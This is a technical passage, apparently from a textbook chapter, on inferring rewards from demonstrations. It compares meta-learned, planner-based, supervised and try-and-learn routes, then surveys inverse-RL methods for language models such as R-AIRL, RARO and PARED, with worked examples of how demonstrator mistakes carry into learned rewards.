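Training on more tasks with unknown rewards doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, in which the reward is negated and the demonstrator favours worse actions, because that explanation fits every task. Meta-inverse reinforcement learning rules it out only by assuming a likelihood in which better actions are more probable.

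The method also assumes that the rewards are known, and whoever supplies them decides what counts as a mistake. Suppose the demonstrator avoids box a in 60 per cent of trials because its lid sometimes jams and pinches fingers. If the reward labels include only the coins inside, the learner will correct this avoidance as a mistake and send people to the box that hurts them. Nobody could detect the problem from the demonstrations, because they would be the same if the demonstrator had avoided the box by mistake.

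The remaining assumption is that the demonstrator and the task come from the same population as in training. Meta-learning from known rewards therefore replaces a theory of how people err with examples of their errors. The wrong examples can do as much harm as a wrong theory, as the case of the 60 per cent demonstrator shows.

Planner learning and supervised inference give different results when the demonstrator stays the same but some rewards become more common. In the earlier example, the demonstrator picked a three times, b five times and c twice. Given those picks, the reward (2, 1, 0) was about 90 per cent likely when (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0) were equally common. If (1, 2, 0) becomes nine times as common as (2, 1, 0), the same picks make the two about equally likely. An observer with a learned likelihood can calculate this from the new prior, but a supervised predictor keeps giving the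 old answer until someone retrains it.

### Letting the learner try the task

The learner can also test its interpretation of a demonstration. In *Watch, Try, Learn* (Zhou, Jang and colleagues, 2019), a robot watches one demonstration, tries the task once, receives feedback on whether it succeeded, and then tries again. It infers a policy without producing a reward function.

Zhou and colleagues train two policies. The first takes one demonstration as input and learns to predict the actions in another demonstration of the same task. They then freeze this policy, run it on every training task, and record its attempts and whether each succeeded. The second policy takes a demonstration and an attempt as input, and also learns to predict the actions in a different demonstration. Because the policies are separate, training the second doesn't change the attempts it learns from, so the robot doesn't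 have to collect new ones after each update.

Their tasks were ambiguous by design. In one, a person using virtual-reality equipment pressed one of two buttons, and the buttons then swapped places. If the person had pressed a red button on the left, the robot couldn't tell whether to press the left button or the red one, but it could find out with a single attempt. The other tasks involved grasping, pushing and placing kitchenware.

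The robot succeeded on new objects 42 per cent of the time after one demonstration and one attempt, compared with 30 per cent for a version that had only the demonstration. Behaviour cloning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning needed 2,500 attempts at each task to reach 39 per cent.

In Bayesian terms, the attempt adds another factor:

P(R | D, result) ∝ P(result | R, attempt) × P(D | R) × P(R)

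The new factor doesn't depend on how the demonstrator behaves, so it could correct a wrong demonstrator model. A learner that opened boxes a and b once each and saw their rewards would no longer need the demonstrator's picks to rank them. But Watch, Try, Learn still relies on the demonstrator, because it trains both policies to imitate successful demonstrations. If those demonstrations were flawed, the second policy would learn to reproduce the flaws.

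Later systems first train a model on a wide range of behaviour and represent each task as a list of numbers, z. In *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025), an agent infers z from the rewards it collects while acting. The method in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) infers z from expert demonstrations by reducing the gap between the learner's policy and the expert's, so it relies on the expert performing the task well.

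### Choosing a route

The table compares the routes by the data they need, what a person can check, and how a failure is likely to show.

| Route | Data needed | What a person can inspect | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written likelihood | Demonstrations of the new task, and usually a model or simulator of its environment | Every assumption about the demonstrator | Wrong predictions when the options change |
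| Learned prior | Demonstrations of many related tasks, usually with their environments (1,004 tasks in the house experiment), then one to five of the new task | The likelihood, but not the prior, which is spread across network weights | A poor fit to new kinds of task; a consistent bias may give no sign |
| Learned planner | Behaviour in many tasks with known rewards (7,000 policies in the grid experiment) | The behaviour it predicts for any chosen reward | Extreme rewards, or behaviour that no reward explains |
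| Supervised inference | Demonstrations and labelled states from many tasks (1,280 tasks in the main robot experiments) | The predicted rewards, but not the reasons for them | Often none until a learner exploits an error in the reward |
| Demonstration and attempt | Successful demonstrations of many tasks (768 in the kitchenware experiment), and a success label for each attempt | The attempts | The second attempt also fails |

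A hand-written likelihood is the better choice when known-reward tasks are unavailable, or when the demonstrator's errors are mostly slips or come from a bias that the observer understands. It is also easier to correct than a trained network. If someone puts a lamp above box a, making the box easier to notice, an observer whose model includes a noticing rate can simply raise it. A network trained on thousands of sessions has no single parameter for that rate.

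A learned prior works well when demonstrators are skilled and related tasks keep arriving, each with only a few demonstrations. PEMIRL's results in the Liu and Zhang comparison suggest that it makes little sense for a single new task. It is also a poor way to correct for a demonstrator's consistent bias.

When the demonstrator's bias is consistent but nobody can describe it, tasks with known rewards are worth collecting. Learning a planner is preferable if the mix of rewards may change or if people want to see what behaviour the model predicts for a given reward. So far it has worked only on small grids, and its approximate planning is a serious handicap. Supervised inference has stronger results and can also handle gestures, which no planner that pursues the reward would produce. But it needs many labelled tasks that resemble the new one, which in practice requires a good simulator.

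Letting the learner try the task is attractive when someone can easily recognise success and a failed attempt does no damage. It is a bad way to find out whether a patient wanted a higher dose, because a wrong attempt could harm the patient.

The routes can also be combined. The most useful way may be to give the new demonstrator a few tasks with known rewards before relying on a model trained on other people. For the demonstrator who notices box a 60 per cent of the time, 100 picks from boxes known to hold 2, 1 and 0 would give an estimated noticing rate of 60 per cent, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. For any rate within one standard error of that estimate, the inversion puts the reward in box a between 1.7 and 2.5, instead of at 7.5.

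## Rewards learned from demonstrations for language models

Developers often teach a language model to answer questions by supervised fine-tuning. They collect prompts with answers written by people or by a stronger model, then adjust the model's weights to make those answers more probable. This amounts to behaviour cloning for text, so the model picks up the writers' mistakes along with their skill. Several groups have therefore tried to infer a reward from the same answers.

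### Text as a series of choices

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Writing can be treated as a Markov decision process in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The transitions are deterministic because choosing a token adds it to the end of the text. Researchers usually set the discount factor to 1. A demonstration is a written answer, sometimes with the reasoning that led to it.

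In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) use a coarser version in which the state is the prompt and the action is the whole answer. The task then has a single step, as in the boxes example, but there are too many possible answers to list. An answer-level reward gives one score for the whole answer, so it can't locate the good and bad parts as a token-level reward can.

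Potential shaping is less harmful for language models than in a maze, because adding a token works the same way in every task. Shaping therefore can't change which answer to a prompt scores highest, but the demonstrator's mistakes are still a problem.

### Fine-tuning as inverse reinforcement learning

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, proved that supervised fine-tuning is already a form of inverse reinforcement learning, under certain assumptions. They start from inverse soft Q-learning, a 2021 method by Divyansh Garg and colleagues that searches for Q-values instead of rewards. It assumes a maximum causal entropy demonstrator, here with β = 1, so log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). With a discount factor of 1 and no penalty on the size of rewards, the method maximises the average over demonstrations of

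Σ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)] − V(s₀)

Each term in the sum is the reward for one token, by the soft Bellman equation. Adding and subtracting V(sₜ) turns it into log π(aₜ | sₜ) + V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁). The differences in V add up to V(s₀), because no value remains once the answer ends, and this cancels the last term. That leaves

Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

This is the log-probability of the demonstration, which is exactly what supervised fine-tuning maximises. Rearranging the same equations gives the reward:

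log π(aₜ | sₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

So the fine-tuned model's log-probability for a token is that token's reward plus a potential-shaping term. Cao and colleagues' formula for the feasible set gives the same result when v is zero everywhere.

The result doesn't correct any mistakes, because it assumes that the demonstrator makes only random ones. If each answer is a single token naming a box, a model fine-tuned on answers from the demonstrator who overlooks box a again gives box b the highest reward.

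Li and colleagues also prove that the error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the policy. The proof adds a strongly convex penalty on rewards, which the fine-tuning result leaves out, and assumes that the learner eventually matches the expert exactly. Under those assumptions, the target reward is the one with the smallest penalty, whatever the demonstrations contain, so the theorem provides little evidence about how accurate the token rewards are.

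#### Making the reward usable

Log-probabilities are never positive, so an extra token can't raise an answer's total, and a model that maximises the total tends to stop early. Li and colleagues fix this by subtracting the log-probability that the same model gave the token halfway through fine-tuning:

r̂(s, a) = log π_final(a | s) − log π_halfway(a | s)

This rewards tokens that became more probable in the second half of training, which aren't necessarily the ones the demonstrator prefers. Suppose the halfway model picks boxes a, b and c 60, 20 and 20 per cent of the time, and the final model picks them 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 per cent of the time. The rewards are then 0.10, 0.20 and −0.80, so b gets the highest reward although the demonstrator chose a most often.

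One of the demonstrator models that Zeng and colleagues describe could justify the subtraction. It assumes that people start from a default policy π₀ and depart from it where the reward makes that worthwhile, so the probability of an action is proportional to π₀ exp(r/β). The log of the ratio of the demonstrators' policy to π₀ is then the reward divided by β, plus a term that depends only on the state. This justifies the subtraction only if π₀ is the half-trained model, and I see no reason why it would be.

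The reward was still useful in practice. Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on 100,000 prompts with answers, then trained them further on r̂ using the same prompts. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the new models to the fine-tuned ones in 55 to 67 per cent of comparisons. Without the subtraction, the figure was 40 to 51 per cent. When the researchers changed a correct 1.2 to 2.2 in one worked problem about overtime pay, the altered digit received a low reward, and the rewards for most other tokens did not change. The researchers did not test flawed demonstrations.

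### Critics that reward resemblance

Other methods, such as AIRL, are adversarial and reward the model for answers that a critic misclassifies as the expert's. If the model and the critic both learn perfectly, the model copies the expert, including the expert's faults. The critic could easily distinguish a model that always picked box a from the demonstrator who overlooks that box, so the model would lose reward.

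Kim and colleagues' tool-use experiment had imperfect demonstrators, but it relied on a baseline that contained the same mistakes. The adversarial methods below learn mostly from skilled people or much stronger models.

#### Reasoning traces

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a critic on reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that comes before an answer. Their method, R-AIRL, estimates the probability D that a token belongs to good reasoning, and the token's reward is log D − log(1 − D). A critic that only separates expert traces from the model's may learn to recognise the expert's style, so the researchers sort the traces differently:

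- The good traces are the expert's, plus any of the model's that reach the same final answer as the expert.
- The bad traces are the model's other attempts, plus expert traces into which the researchers have inserted errors, such as a changed number.

To measure the effect, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model solved 31 per cent of the problems with the plain split between expert and model, and 56 per cent with sorting by final answer. Sorting also raised the correlation between reward and correctness from 0.18 to 0.47. Rewarding only resemblance to the demonstrations thus worked badly, even though the demonstrations were good.

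The remedy depends on the expert's final answers being correct, because a trace that reaches the correct answer is classed as bad when the expert's answer is wrong. Comparing traces with correct expert answers is much like using an answer key, although Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as needing no external verifier.

Three language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters solved 81 to 90 per cent of GSM8K problems when trained with R-AIRL on demonstrations written by people, and 67 to 77 per cent when trained with supervised fine-tuning. Training directly on an answer key gave 83 to 92 per cent. On two sets of medical and general exam questions, where language models wrote the demonstrations, R-AIRL improved on fine-tuning by at most about 2.5 points, and one of the three models did worse with R-AIRL than with fine-tuning on both sets.

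Each figure comes from the best of three versions, which reward only the last token, every fifteenth token or every token. Rewarding only the last token was usually best, while rewarding every token cut one model's GSM8K score to 38 per cent.

The critic is also useful after training. When it chose one of a model's 16 answers, accuracy improved in 26 of 27 settings, typically by two or three points. It can also help locate errors. The researchers inserted one error into a correct trace and looked for the sharpest fall in reward. With the best critic, the fall came within seven tokens of the error 86 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent by chance. The researchers had trained the critics on the same kinds of error, so this is weak evidence that a critic would find unfamiliar ones.

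#### Comparing two answers

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trains a language model on demonstrations that contain expert answers but no reasoning, so the model must learn to reason without examples of reasoning. Its method, RARO, uses one language model in two roles. As the policy, the model reasons and writes an answer. As the critic, it compares that answer with the expert's and either chooses which one is the expert's or declares a tie. On the mathematics tasks, the critic receives a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie, and the policy receives 1 when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie.

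The critic can declare a tie so that it doesn't have to guess between equally good answers, which would make the policy's reward noisy. The researchers also keep showing the critic old answers. Without this step, the policy cycled through tricks the critic had forgotten, and the smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath, a set of harder mathematics problems, fell from 41 to 35 per cent.

The table gives accuracy on two mathematics tasks and, for poetry, how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the published one. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. The best alternative is the highest score among the methods without an answer checker, including fine-tuning.

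| Task and model size | Source of demonstrations | Fine-tuning | Best alternative | RARO | Training with an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | GPT-5 | 40.7% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | Reference answers | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | Published poems | 5.9% | 5.9% | 25.0% | Not available |

Some of RARO's advantage over fine-tuning comes from reasoning before answering. On Countdown, the fine-tuned model stayed at 40.7 per cent however many tokens it could use, while RARO reached 61.3 per cent with 4,096 tokens. But the best alternative on DeepMath also reasoned first, and RARO beat it by 8 points. Cai and colleagues also used the critic to run a knockout tournament among 16 answers to each DeepMath problem, which raised the largest model's accuracy from 58 to 68 per cent.

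The Countdown demonstrations were all correct, because the researchers discarded every problem that GPT-5 failed to solve. Their correctness matters because the critic is rewarded for identifying the expert's answer, even if the model's answer is better. If the expert often made the same mistake, the critic could recognise the model's answers because they were correct. It could also recognise a model's poems if they were noticeably better than the published ones, though with a win rate of 25 per cent, the model was far from writing such poems.

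### A reward with eight readable features

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) presents PARED, a method that limits the critic's input to eight numbers per answer: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the shares of five topics, and the length. The critic is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their products, and it is trained to distinguish expert answers from the model's. The reward is the log of the estimated probability that an answer is the expert's, and anyone can read the regression's weights.

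The main experiment used 4,000 demonstrations from GPT-5.1, half addressed to adults and half to children, with a separate reward for each audience. Another language model compared the trained models' answers with those of the original 3-billion-parameter model. The models trained with fine-tuning alone won 79.0 per cent of the decided comparisons, those trained with PARED alone won 72.1 per cent, and those trained with fine-tuning followed by PARED won 85.8 per cent.

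Learning the weights from demonstrations did not always help. After fine-tuning, maximising the simple average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores gave a win rate of 73.8 per cent on this model, well below PARED's. On a second model, Gemma 3 4B, the simple average won 75.9 per cent and PARED only 61.8 per cent. PARED's reward was also only modestly useful for choosing among finished answers, as the answer it scored highest out of 16 beat a random one in 58 per cent of decided comparisons.

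The readable weights helped to explain one failure. When Wiliński and colleagues fitted the reward once and kept it fixed, the fine-tuned model's answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The weights on length were positive, so the model could raise its reward by writing more. Refitting the reward during training kept answers to about 648 tokens and raised the win rate from 58.1 to 85.8 per cent. Keeping the reward fixed but leaving length out of the features gave a win rate of 83.7 per cent.

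The choice of features also determines which of the demonstrators' faults the model learns from the reward. If the helpfulness score doesn't penalize a false statement, the reward probably won't either. If the demonstrators were less helpful than the model, the regression would tend to reward unhelpfulness. A person who saw the negative weight on helpfulness could correct it, but they would have to rely on their own view of what counts as a mistake.

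### Inferring a reward from preference examples

Many developers learn rewards from preference labels, in which a person says which of two answers is better. Zeng and colleagues treat a label as a choice between two given answers and a demonstration as a choice, in principle, among all possible answers. Nobody considers all of them, so a model of demonstrations can easily be wrong about which answers the demonstrator had in mind.

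As with rankings, a labeller can recognise a good answer without being able to write one. But labels provide no direct evidence about answers that nobody wrote.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) comes close to meta-learned reward inference. Sun, Xu and Wei train a transformer on preference labels from many people, each with a different reward. From a few of a new person's labels, it then predicts that person's next choice without changing its weights. Schwarzer and colleagues trained their network on true rewards, but this transformer is trained only on labels, so it can learn how people differ but has no independent evidence of mistakes they share.

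Sun and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer with one attention layer can fail to infer a person's reward even from unlimited examples. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For each example, the transformer multiplies the label, +1 or −1, by the difference between the two answers' features. It then averages the results and applies a fixed linear map to estimate the person's weights.

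To see what goes wrong, suppose there is only one feature, and the two answers always differ by 1 in it. A person whose weight is 1 chooses the higher answer 73.1 per cent of the time, so the chosen answer exceeds the rejected one by 0.46 on average. A person whose weight is 3 chooses the higher answer 95.3 per cent of the time, and the average is 0.91. Multiplying these averages by 2.16 gives the correct weight for the first person but 1.96 for the second. The transformer would then predict that the second person chooses the higher answer only 88 per cent of the time, and more examples would not correct the error.

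The paper's introduction goes further and describes adaptation from such labels as impossible even for expressive transformers. The one-feature case doesn't support that. The log odds of 95.3 per cent are 3, so the labels contain the right weight, and a model that could compute a logarithm would find it.

The researchers address this by adding the time each person took to decide, which carries information about how strong the preference is. They report that this made predictions for new people more robust on both synthetic data and records of real human decisions. With long written answers, though, decision time would also depend on how quickly the person reads.
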